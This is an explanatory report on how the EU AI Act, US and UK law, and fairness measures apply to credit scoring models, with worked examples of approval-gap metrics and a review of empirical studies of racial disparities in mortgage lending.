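A credit scoring system is high-risk even if bank staff use its scores to make the final decision on every loan themselves, because the Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose.

### Whether a scorecard is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system partly by its capability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude "linear or logistic regression methods" on the grounds that such methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. A bank with an ordinary scorecard could conclude from this that the Act does not cover the scorecard.

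It would be taking a risk, because the passage is about systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission treats learning from labelled examples as a standard form of machine learning, and fitting a scorecard to thousands of loans marked good or bad is learning of this kind. If logistic regression, the industry's default method, fell outside the Act, point 5(b) would also fail to cover many of the systems that decide who gets a loan.

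There is also a serious argument that some scorecards fall outside the definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of techniques that included "statistical approaches", but legislators dropped the list. They also wrote in the recitals that the definition should not cover systems that follow rules defined solely by people. A scorecard comes closer to that description if an analyst, rather than an algorithm, chose its bands and variables. Poretschkin and Naeven draw the line in the same place. But even a hand-built scorecard's coefficients are estimated from data.

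The draft classification guidelines do not settle this question and refer banks back to the earlier guidelines. A cautious bank will treat any scorecard with coefficients estimated from data as an AI system, but a less cautious one has a reason to build its scorecards by hand, since the two versions that Poretschkin and Naeven tested were almost equally accurate. Applicants would then get similar scores with fewer safeguards.

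### What counts as assessing a person's creditworthiness

The European Commission counts a number, a ranking or a label as a credit score. Its draft gives these examples of systems inside and outside point 5(b).

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Score based on payment behaviour and income, for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Credit bureau's score that a lender, landlord or telecoms firm uses | Yes |
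| One system that scores applicants and sets their interest rate | Yes |
| Bank's capital model that also helps decide applications | Yes |
| Separate pricing system that takes a credit score as an input | No |
| Model that only calculates the bank's capital requirements | No |
| Model that only monitors existing loans for internal risk control | No |
| Model that assesses only companies, from their accounts | No |
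| Model that values only the collateral | No |
| Model used only for premium credit cards, travel loans or margin loans | No |

The most important of these exclusions is pricing. The wording of the Act supports it, because the next point of Annex III, on life and health insurance, includes "risk assessment and pricing" and point 5(b) does not mention pricing. But a high enough price excludes people as effectively as a refusal. The Commission narrows the gap by treating connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a bank cannot avoid the rules by splitting one tool in two. A separate pricing model is still not covered by point 5(b). If it leads to higher prices for women, they will have to rely on the sex equality directive.

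The Commission excludes travel loans and premium cards because it reads point 5(b) as limited to essential services, the subject of that part's heading in the annex. This exclusion will help few lenders, because the company that built the model has to show that it isn't intended for any essential purpose, and a bank normally uses one model for all its personal loans.

The treatment of small businesses is unclear. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business dealings, but says that a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a self-employed plumber owes business debts personally. Point 5(b) does not cover scoring an owner who backs a loan to their limited company, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

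### Fraud checks and minor tasks

The fraud exception covers tools that detect forged payslips, altered identity documents or suspicious patterns in applications. As long as fraud detection is the system's main purpose, the European Commission would keep the system outside point 5(b) even if a lender uses its output in the credit assessment. This is generous to lenders. If a fraud tool flags applicants who have a prepaid phone, a new bank account and a recent address, and the lender refuses anyone it flags, many of those refused will be recent migrants, and the tool will affect them as much as a low score would. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply, though equality law and the Consumer Credit Directive would still cover the refusal.

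The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering checks, but the Commission considers them outside point 5(b) anyway unless a lender links them to the credit assessment.

Article 6(3) lets a company exempt an otherwise high-risk system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects deviations from past decisions without replacing them, or only prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot qualify. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, and it lists economic situation and reliability as examples. A credit score evaluates both, so a scoring model cannot qualify.

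Software used alongside the scoring model can sometimes avoid being classed as high-risk. For example, a program that converts scanned payslips into a table of figures or spots duplicate documents performs a procedural task. If it also ranks the documents by usefulness, the task is no longer procedural. A company that treats its system as not high-risk has to write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and an authority that disagrees can reclassify it.

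The Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers scores that are based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics and lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. An ordinary credit score based on financial records is not social scoring, but a lender that bought data on school discipline or online behaviour to lower people's scores would come close to breaking the ban.

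### Banks that already have rules for their models

Banking law's internal ratings-based approach lets large banks use their own estimates of default to calculate how much capital they need. To get approval, they have to show that the ratings also play an essential part in lending decisions. A bank might therefore use the same model to calculate capital and to decide on loans, and DLA Piper (2026) describes fitting the AI Act onto the existing rules for such models as a key challenge for the sector.

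Under the draft, a model used for both credit scoring and capital calculations is high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. If a bank has two systems and the credit-scoring system takes the capital model's output as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. The Commission leaves banks and authorities to decide case by case where one system ends and the next begins. A bank with a single model can avoid extending the Act to its capital calculations by splitting the model in two, but it must then maintain and reconcile both.

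The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the AI Act with EU banking law and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. Under its guidelines on loan origination, it already expects banks that use automated models to have procedures for detecting and preventing bias. Banks will therefore meet much of the AI Act by documenting existing controls in a new form. A fintech lender without a banking licence may have far fewer controls in place.

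### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has most of the duties, including the conformity assessment.

A bank that builds a model for its own lending is both its provider and its deployer. It becomes the provider when it first uses the model on real applications. According to the draft, testing a changed capital model outside live operations does not count as such use while the bank waits for its supervisor's approval.

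With a bureau score, the bureau is the provider if it developed the system. In the Commission's example, the bureau is also the deployer, and the lender is a third party that uses the result. On that reading, a bank that receives a score from the bureau and refuses everyone below 600 has no duties under the Act for the bureau's system. But the bank chooses the cut-off, which largely determines how many people from each group get a loan, while the bureau has to assess the system's effects without controlling the cut-off. Under data protection law, by contrast, the Court of Justice has treated the bureau's score itself as a decision where lenders draw strongly on it. A bank that feeds the bureau's score into a model of its own is the provider of that second system, and so has duties under the Act.

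The third case is a vendor's model that the bank retrains. Suppose a vendor trains a credit model on two million loans from several countries, and a Portuguese bank refits it on 60,000 of its own. Before the refit, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", a change that the vendor did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the vendor's documents provide for refitting the same variables once a year within set limits, the bank can do so and remain a deployer. If it adds data on applicants' bank transactions, it probably takes over the provider's duties. It also takes them over if it puts its own name on the vendor's system, even if it changes nothing else.

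The European Union's amending regulation makes this less daunting for the bank by requiring the original vendor to provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. The authorities can fine a vendor that refuses. A vendor is exempt only if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption can apply to the maker of a general prediction tool, but not to a vendor that sells a credit model, because the model was high-risk from the start.

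### The dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that they apply once technical standards were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for creditworthiness systems. Legislators dropped the link to standards and fixed the date at 2 December 2027. Their regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

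They gave late standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. The dates for lenders' other duties did not change, so the Consumer Credit Directive has applied a year ahead of the high-risk rules.

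The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union's regulation adds that the date of the first copy also counts for later copies. If a vendor sells its credit model to one bank in October 2027, another bank can buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and still fall within the grace period. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and lenders a reason not to redesign old models, even when a redesign would make them fairer.

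It is still unclear how much a lender can change an old scorecard before the Act applies to it. For banks with approved capital models, the draft guidelines refer to banking law's definition of a material change. A lender without such a model has no comparable definition, and may not know whether its yearly refit is a large enough change.

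## Measuring unequal outcomes when race or sex is not recorded

A lender needs to know applicants' race to tell whether its model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants. In the United States, the law stops most lenders from asking, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses. Lenders in the UK and the EU may ask, but only under data protection rules that many find hard to apply. A lender that has the data must choose a measure, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same loans.

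### What a US lender may ask

Regulation B prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions. The CFPB explained in its 2026 rule that if a lender asks about a protected characteristic, such as marital status, for a purpose that the statute does not list, the question itself is direct evidence that the lender may have considered the answer.

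Home loans are the main exception. When people apply for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, Regulation B requires the lender to ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes many lenders report most of these details. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they do so in person, the lender must record their ethnicity, race and sex based on their appearance or surname. A bank can therefore compare approvals by race directly for mortgages but not for credit cards.

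Lenders may also ask about race or sex as part of a "self-test", a study that is designed to check their own compliance and produces information not in their loan files. In 1996, Congress encouraged such tests by generally barring regulators and plaintiffs from obtaining the results if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. This protection does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is how most lenders would test a credit model.

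### Estimating race from a surname and an address

For sex, a tester can use first names. For race, the usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the research organisation RAND developed. It starts with census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / Σ [P(race | surname) × P(area | race)]

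The sum in the denominator runs over all racial groups, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans, 2 in every 100,000 white Americans and 2 in every 100,000 people from other groups. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 2.4, 1.2 and 0.2. Dividing each product by their total, 3.8, gives her a 63% chance of being Black, a 32% chance of being white and a 5% chance of belonging to another group.

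If an applicant has an estimated 63% probability of being Black and 32% of being white, the tester can count her as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one. Alternatively, the tester can assign people to a group only when the probability passes a threshold, often 80%, which excludes her from the analysis.

BISG works worst where surnames are weak evidence of race. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so their estimates depend heavily on address, and BISG tends to miss Black people who live in mixed or mostly white neighbourhoods. In 2014 the consultants Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane checked BISG against mortgage applications on which people had stated their race. With an 80% probability threshold, it identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants. The trade association of finance companies that commissioned the study wanted to discredit BISG, but the method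 does have this weakness.

These errors can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 8,000 applicants from group A and 42.5% of 2,000 applicants from group B, an approval ratio of 0.71. A tester's estimates wrongly place 800 people from B in group A and 400 people from A in group B. If the misplaced people are approved at the same rates as the rest of their true groups, the tester will calculate approval rates of 58.3% and 46.9%, and a ratio of 0.80. The gap looks smaller because each estimated group includes people from the other.

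The misplaced people may not be typical, however. Suppose the 1,200 people from B whom the tester identifies correctly live in poorer and more segregated areas, and the lender therefore approves only 35% of them, compared with 54% of the 800 whom the tester misses. The 400 people from A whom the tester places in B live in the same poor areas, and the lender approves 45% of them. The tester will see a ratio of 0.62, which overstates the gap. A lender that relies on estimates should therefore check them against its own mortgage data, if it has any, before drawing conclusions about its other loans.

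The CFPB used this kind of estimate in 2013, when it accused the car lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more. In late 2025, some supporters of the CFPB's proposed rule on ECOA asked it to confirm that lenders may keep using proxies to test themselves. They argued that lenders still have to consider unintended effects under other federal and state laws, and that the estimates help lenders plan lending in underserved communities. The CFPB declined, adding that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws.

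The CFPB did not call it illegal to estimate applicants' race in order to measure unequal outcomes, and the text of the rule gives little reason to think it is. Regulation B lets a lender consider any information it obtains so long as it does not use the information to discriminate, and the new commentary prohibits proxies only when they are intended to help or hurt people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that keeps its estimates of race out of the scoring system is not using them for either purpose. It would be illegal for the lender to use the same estimates to give extra points to applicants with typically Black surnames.

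### What UK data protection law allows

British rules do not forbid lenders from asking about ethnicity, but the law treats ethnic origin as special category data. Lenders therefore need both a lawful basis and a separate condition for using it, as the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Special category data*. Sex and age are not special category data, so lenders need only a lawful basis to test for unequal outcomes by either.

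Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) contains the most useful condition. It covers processing that is necessary to review whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain equality. The lender must have a written policy on how it handles the data. It may not rely on the condition to make decisions about a particular person, or if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. If a person asks in writing, the lender must also stop using their data for this purpose within a reasonable period.

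A bank can therefore use ethnicity under paragraph 8 to test its scorecard, but not to calculate anyone's score. It does not need to ask every customer. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives the example of a recruiter that asks a sample of job applicants about their religion to test software that scores CVs. If a lender got answers from 400 applicants in group B, it could estimate that group's 42.5% approval rate to within about five percentage points. This assumes the people who answered were typical, but those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

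Estimating ethnicity does not avoid these conditions. The ICO treats a deliberate inference about someone's ethnicity as special category data even if it is wrong. The estimates are also less reliable in Britain, because American developers built many of the most popular tools. A technical study that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned for *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) found that developers often tested the accuracy of their own tools, each on a different dataset. A high overall accuracy rate can also hide poor results for minorities. In another study, for example, all three gender-detection tools misjudged the gender of people with Chinese given names.

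The centre concluded that asking people directly was likely to remain the best option for many organisations. The public seems to agree, since only 36% of people in the centre's survey were fairly comfortable with proxies. The centre also hoped that trusted third parties would collect the data for lenders and others, but it knew of none in Britain that did so.

Surveys can fill some of the gap. In the FCA's Financial Lives survey, 16% of people of "other" ethnicity, 9% of Black people and 6% of white people said that a firm had declined them for a financial product in the past two years, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Financial Services firms' personal data use*. Because these are shares of people rather than applications, a group that applies more often will report more refusals even if lenders treat its applications the same way. Researchers therefore cannot use these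 figures to calculate approval ratios or judge one lender's model.

### What the EU changed in 2026

EU data protection law also restricts the use of special category data, such as ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The EU's amending regulation replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that uses a vendor's credit model can therefore test it with ethnicity data, which Article 10(5) did not allow.

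The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data.
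- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing will be awkward in credit scoring, where a vendor often builds the model and a bank holds the applications. Read literally, it stops the bank from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor, so the bank would have to run the tests itself and send the vendor only the results. The duty to delete the data makes it harder to repeat a test in later years or to prove to a court how the lender reached its figures.

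Article 4a allows lenders to use sensitive data but doesn't help them get it. Applicants don't have to provide it, and a bank that has never asked about ethnicity will still have no ethnicity data to test with. The amendment also creates no duty to look for bias, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That duty comes from the Act's data rules, which will apply to providers of high-risk systems from December 2027. Legislators brought Article 4a in earlier so that providers could prepare.

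If a bank is right that its hand-built scorecard is not an AI system, it avoids the high-risk duties but also loses the permission in Article 4a. It would then need another legal basis, such as explicit consent, to test the scorecard by ethnicity. EU equality law applies to the scorecard either way.

### Four measures of the same decisions

The invented lender can now look at repayment as well as approvals. The table includes the number of applicants who would repay if they got the loan, a figure no real lender would have.

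| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 7,200 | 1,700 |
| Approved | 4,800 | 850 |
| Approved and default | 192 | 34 |

Testers commonly use four measures. For the second, suppose the cut-off is 600 and the average score is 613 in group A and 591 in group B.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio | B's approval rate ÷ A's approval rate | 60% | 42.5% | 0.71 |
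| Standardised mean difference | (A's mean score − B's mean score) ÷ s | 613 | 591 | 0.44 |
| Gap in approvals among good payers | Approved good payers ÷ all good payers, A minus B | 64% | 48% | 16 points |
| Gap in default rates among the approved | Defaults ÷ approvals, B minus A | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

The approval ratio needs no data on repayment, so a lender can calculate it as soon as it has made its decisions. It treats every refusal alike, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

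The standardised mean difference compares the scores themselves. Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of scores within the two groups:

s = √{[(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)}

Each n is the number of applicants in a group, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the groups' scores. With a pooled standard deviation of 50 points, the 22-point difference comes to 0.44. This measure does not depend on the cut-off, so it suits a lender that has not yet chosen one or that uses scores to set interest rates. It can mislead, because two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of applicants below 600.

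The gap in approvals among good payers compares people who deserved a loan, in the sense that they would have repaid it. Good payers had a 64% chance of approval in group A (4,608 of 7,200) and a 48% chance in group B (816 of 1,700). An applicant in group B could fairly call this discrimination in the everyday sense.

The lender could answer that its approved borrowers in both groups default at the same rate, 4%, but equal default rates do not prove that it holds both groups to the same standard. Suppose that half of the approved borrowers in A have a 1% risk of default and half have a 7% risk, while every approved borrower in B has a 4% risk. Both groups would still default at 4%, with 192 defaults in A and 34 in B. The lender would be accepting applicants from A with a 7% risk and might be refusing anyone in B with a risk above 4%.

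### The four-fifths convention

Many testers treat an approval ratio below 0.80 as a warning. The figure comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests and other ways of selecting employees. The agencies generally regarded a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but not proof. They accepted that a smaller difference could matter and that a larger one could be due to chance.

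The guidelines do not cover credit. Regulation B never included the figure, even when it contained the effects test, and neither the Equality Act nor the EU directives set a minimum ratio. A lender with a ratio of 0.71 therefore has a reason to investigate but has not broken a numerical limit, and a ratio of 0.85 does not give a lender a safe harbour.

The approval ratio can also hide large differences in refusals. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, yet the lender refuses the second group five times as often. When there are few applicants, a low ratio may be due to chance. If a credit union approves 48 of 80 applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B, its ratio is 0.67, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the credit union treated both groups alike. With 10,000 applicants, chance is not a believable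 explanation for even a ratio of 0.71.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let a be a group's approval rate, d the default rate among its approved applicants, r the share of all its applicants who would repay, and g the share of its good payers who get approved. There are two ways to work out the share of the group that both gets a loan and repays it, and they must give the same answer:

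a × (1 − d) = r × g

For group A, 0.60 × 0.96 and 0.90 × 0.64 both equal 0.576. For group B, 0.425 × 0.96 and 0.85 × 0.48 both equal 0.408.

If a lender approves some applicants, a, d and g cannot all be the same for both groups, whatever model or cut-off it uses. Since r = a(1 − d)/g, equal values of all three would make r equal too, but r is 90% in group A and 85% in group B. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016.

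The equation also shows how much of the approval gap the difference in repayment can explain. If the lender kept default rates at 4% and approved 64% of good payers in both groups, the approval ratio would be 0.85/0.90, or 0.94. The actual ratio is 0.71. Most of the gap comes from approving a smaller share of good payers in group B, so the lender cannot use the mathematical conflict to excuse a gap of that size.

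Making one measure equal can make the others less equal. Suppose the lender approves another 350 people from group B, taking those closest to the cut-off, so that both groups have a 60% approval rate. If 12% of the 350 default, the default rate in B rises to 6.3%, against 4% in A. Good payers in B now have a 66% chance of approval, against 64% in A. The change gives loans to 308 people who repay and 42 who default, and defaulting can do those 42 lasting harm.

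Bakker and colleagues found the same conflict in American credit scores. The scores favor Black borrowers when judged by default rates but disadvantage them when judged by how good payers are scored.

The ICO warns that some fairness measures conflict and leaves each organisation to choose between them in light of its context and equality law. The board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote in its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* that such decisions are legitimate only if society accepts them, and that data scientists should not make them alone. In practice, a bank's risk committee usually has to choose the measure.

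### Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid

A real lender would not know that 7,200 people in group A and 1,700 in group B would repay. It sees whether the 5,650 loans it makes are repaid, but learns nothing directly about the 4,350 people it refuses. The gap in approvals among good payers, arguably the fairest of the four measures, is therefore the one it cannot calculate.

The lender's records put only loose limits on the share of good payers it approved in each group. If all 1,150 refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the lender approved 816 of 1,966 good payers, or 42%. If none would have repaid, it approved 100%. For group A, the range is 59% to 100%. Because these ranges overlap so much, the data alone cannot show which group's good payers were more likely to be approved.

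Lenders use three methods to narrow the range, and each has a weakness.

- **Extending the model.** The lender uses its model's predictions for refused applicants in place of real outcomes. This is circular, because a model that underrates good payers in group B will also report that few of the people it refused were good payers.
- **Looking at other lenders.** A credit bureau may show that a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But these applicants are the ones whom another lender trusted, and a different interest rate may have affected whether they repaid.
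- **Lending to some people below the cut-off.** The lender approves a random sample and waits. This is the most reliable method and the most expensive.

In the example, 266 (23%) of the 1,150 refused applicants in B would default. If the lender approved 100 of them at random, about 23 would default. On loans of $10,000 with a 40% loss on default, that would cost about $92,000 before interest, and the estimated default rate would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The lender would also have to consider whether to knowingly make loans that many borrowers cannot repay. In Britain, the FCA's creditworthiness rules would make it hard to defend lending to anyone whose loan looked unaffordable.

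Because this evidence is missing, a lender should report the difference in outcomes between good payers of different races or sexes as a range, and say which method it used. A single figure would hide the uncertainty in guessing the race or sex of thousands of people.

### Which measure each law points to

In the United States, the effects test starts with the approval ratio or a similar comparison of outcomes, because the first question is whether a practice has a disproportionate effect. The effects test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and to other loans in some states. A lender may argue that the court should compare only qualified applicants. In the example, this would help the lender very little, since the approval ratio among good payers is 0.75.

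Under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA, none of the four measures is decisive for credit cards. A gap matters only as evidence that the lender intentionally treated people differently. It is therefore better to compare applicants with similar files, for example by checking whether loan officers approve white applicants with a score of 590 more often than Black applicants with the same score. The standardised mean difference would not show this, because the discrimination happens after the model has scored the applicants.

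In Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act requires a "particular disadvantage", and the statistics in *Essop* were pass rates, so the approval ratio is the natural starting point. The gap among good payers matters more when the lender tries to justify its rule, because it suggests how many reliable customers the rule turns away to avoid bad loans.

Fair4All Finance, a British organisation that promotes financial inclusion, says that the Consumer Duty's monitoring rules cover more kinds of outcome and that firms should also investigate why a group does worse. To meet this expectation, a lender would have to look at approvals, prices and defaults together, because a group that gets plenty of loans but cannot repay them is not getting a good outcome.

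Comparing prices between groups usually requires controlling for other factors that affect price. *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics*, a study by FCA researchers, modelled mortgage interest rates and tested whether ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or a health condition made a difference after accounting for risk and type of mortgage. It found no difference, but the groups tended to have different types of mortgage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes AI research note on price differences by demographic characteristics* (2025). This suggests that people with the same risk and the same product pay similar rates regardless of these characteristics. But if one group ends up with more expensive products for reasons unrelated to risk, the analysis would miss that difference because it controls for the product. Prices that borrowers paid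 also don't show who failed to get a mortgage.

The EU's race and sex directives use the same idea of a particular disadvantage, so approval rates are also the first thing to compare under them. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't specify a measure, so providers will have to choose one and record why. The gap among good payers best fits the purpose of the data rules, which is to make a model work properly for everyone it scores. Since providers can only estimate that gap, it would be prudent to report the approval ratio as well.

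## Tracing where a gap comes from

The invented lender approved 60% of applicants in group A and 42.5% in group B, and the groups' different repayment rates explained only a small part of that gap. To explain the rest, the lender has to examine its credit files, its variables, its prices and its past decisions. It needs to know the cause because a better model would close some gaps but not others.

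Most of the evidence is American, because US law makes many mortgage lenders record and report applicants' race. One of the few British or European examples is the FCA study that found no ethnic gap in mortgage prices among borrowers with similar risk and the same type of product.

### Differences in income, debt and repayment

A tester can check how far recorded risk explains a gap by fitting this equation to the lender's decisions, first without the x terms and then with them:

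refused = α + β × B + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ + error

Here B is 1 for applicants in group B and 0 for those in group A, and each x is a risk factor such as the credit score or the debt-to-income ratio. Without the x terms, β is the difference in refusal rates between the two groups, and including them limits the comparison to applicants with the same recorded risk.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, applied this approach to confidential US mortgage records that include credit scores. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, and they tended to borrow more relative to their means. The researchers adjusted for these differences and for the recommendations of the automated underwriting systems that Fannie Mae,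 Freddie Mac and federal loan programmes provide. These systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. The adjustments left an unexplained gap of 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

They then asked whether the last 2 points reflected discrimination or risks missing from their data, such as low savings. They ranked lenders by strictness, measured by how often each refused white applicants with a given file. If minority applicants had more of the missing risks, the unexplained gap should be widest at the strictest lenders. The gap was widest there and close to zero at the least strict lenders. This is good evidence that missing risks explain some of the gap, but it does not rule out discrimination, because strict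 lenders may also be biased. In Bhutta and colleagues' 2025 published version, the remaining gap is 1 to 2 points.

Two points out of 18 would amount to about one in nine refusals of Black applicants. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used data on nearly all US mortgage applications and also found that the gaps shrank after they controlled for creditworthiness, but judged the remaining gaps economically meaningful. The unadjusted gap persisted in 2023, when lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, according to figures quoted in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

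A lender can change its cut-off or choose a model with a smaller gap, but neither raises applicants' incomes or clears their old phone bills, so a difference in average risk will remain. The adjustment also wrongly assumes that a credit score of 650 is equally informative about everyone.

### Thin and noisy credit files

A tester can look for this problem by calculating AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy, separately for each group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, did this with the credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. By this measure, VantageScore 3.0 was 7% less accurate for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The figure for minority applicants is less certain because they had to estimate race from names and addresses.

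To see why accuracy matters, consider how a lender should read a score that it knows to be noisy. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, the lender gives the score less weight the noisier it is:

estimate = average + k × (score − average), where k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the spread of true creditworthiness among applicants and τ is the spread of the noise. If the two are equal for white applicants, k is 0.5, and the lender treats a white applicant who scores 20 points above average as 10 points above. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. With the same σ, k falls to 0.17, and the lender treats a minority applicant who scores 20 points above average as about 3 points above. Noise also makes some risky applicants look closer to average than they are, so the lender wrongly approves more risky applicants as well as wrongly rejecting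 more creditworthy ones.

A real lender may not adjust for race in this way, but it can be cautious about a thin file. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people lenders now refuse by mistake. They measured the differences in accuracy directly, but these estimates depend on the assumptions of their lending model.

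They also tested whether better modelling would help by building default models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods with up to 219 variables. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the difference in accuracy, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight. About half of the difference arose because minority applicants' files contained fewer loans, fewer kinds of loan or more past defaults. A lender with this problem therefore needs more data on these applicants, such as the overseas payment record of the nurse who moved to Leeds.

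### Variables that reveal race or sex

A tester can check whether a model is using race through other variables by refitting it on people of one race, as the Federal Reserve did in 2007. A tester can also add race to a simple model and compare its predictions with those of a more complex model without race. If the predictions are similar, the complex model is probably inferring race from other variables.

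In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. They distinguished two ways a better model can affect groups differently. It can reconstruct a missing trait, which they called triangulation, or it can simply be more flexible. For example, a flexible model might find that high debt raises the risk of default much more for people on low incomes than for people on high ones. It would then predict a higher risk for any group with more people in that position, even if it had learned nothing about race.

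Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, mostly because of the models' flexibility. In a VoxEU column, the researchers reported that when they simulated how lenders would use the predictions, machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages but had unequal effects on the interest rates of those who got one. The loans were real, but the lending decisions were simulated, and the data predate today's models.

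A developer can remove a variable that works only as a proxy, but that would not undo the effects of flexibility, because the simpler and more flexible models use the same variables. Blattner and Nelson's results are consistent with this, since adding applicants' group membership to their models improved accuracy very little.

### Prices that do not follow risk

Two borrowers with the same risk may pay different rates because one of them compared more offers. A lender can profit by charging more to borrowers who are unlikely to shop around, and if those borrowers are more often Black or Hispanic, a racial gap in rates follows. To find that gap, a tester has to compare borrowers who cost the lender the same.

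In the American mortgage market, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the default risk of many mortgages in return for fees set mainly by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A difference in interest rates between two borrowers in the same band on both measures should therefore not reflect credit risk. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) compared borrowers within these bands and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more on home-purchase loans and 0.036 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, the first figure comes to about $158 in the first year. The paper put the total at $765 million a year, but the journal version (Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) put it at over $450 million.

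Bhutta and colleagues found smaller rate gaps in 2018 and 2019, of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, along with slightly higher fees. The two results are hard to compare because they cover partly different years and loans. Comparing rates alone can also mislead, because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate. Neither result proves that shopping habits cause the gaps, since a price gap does not show why the lender charged more.

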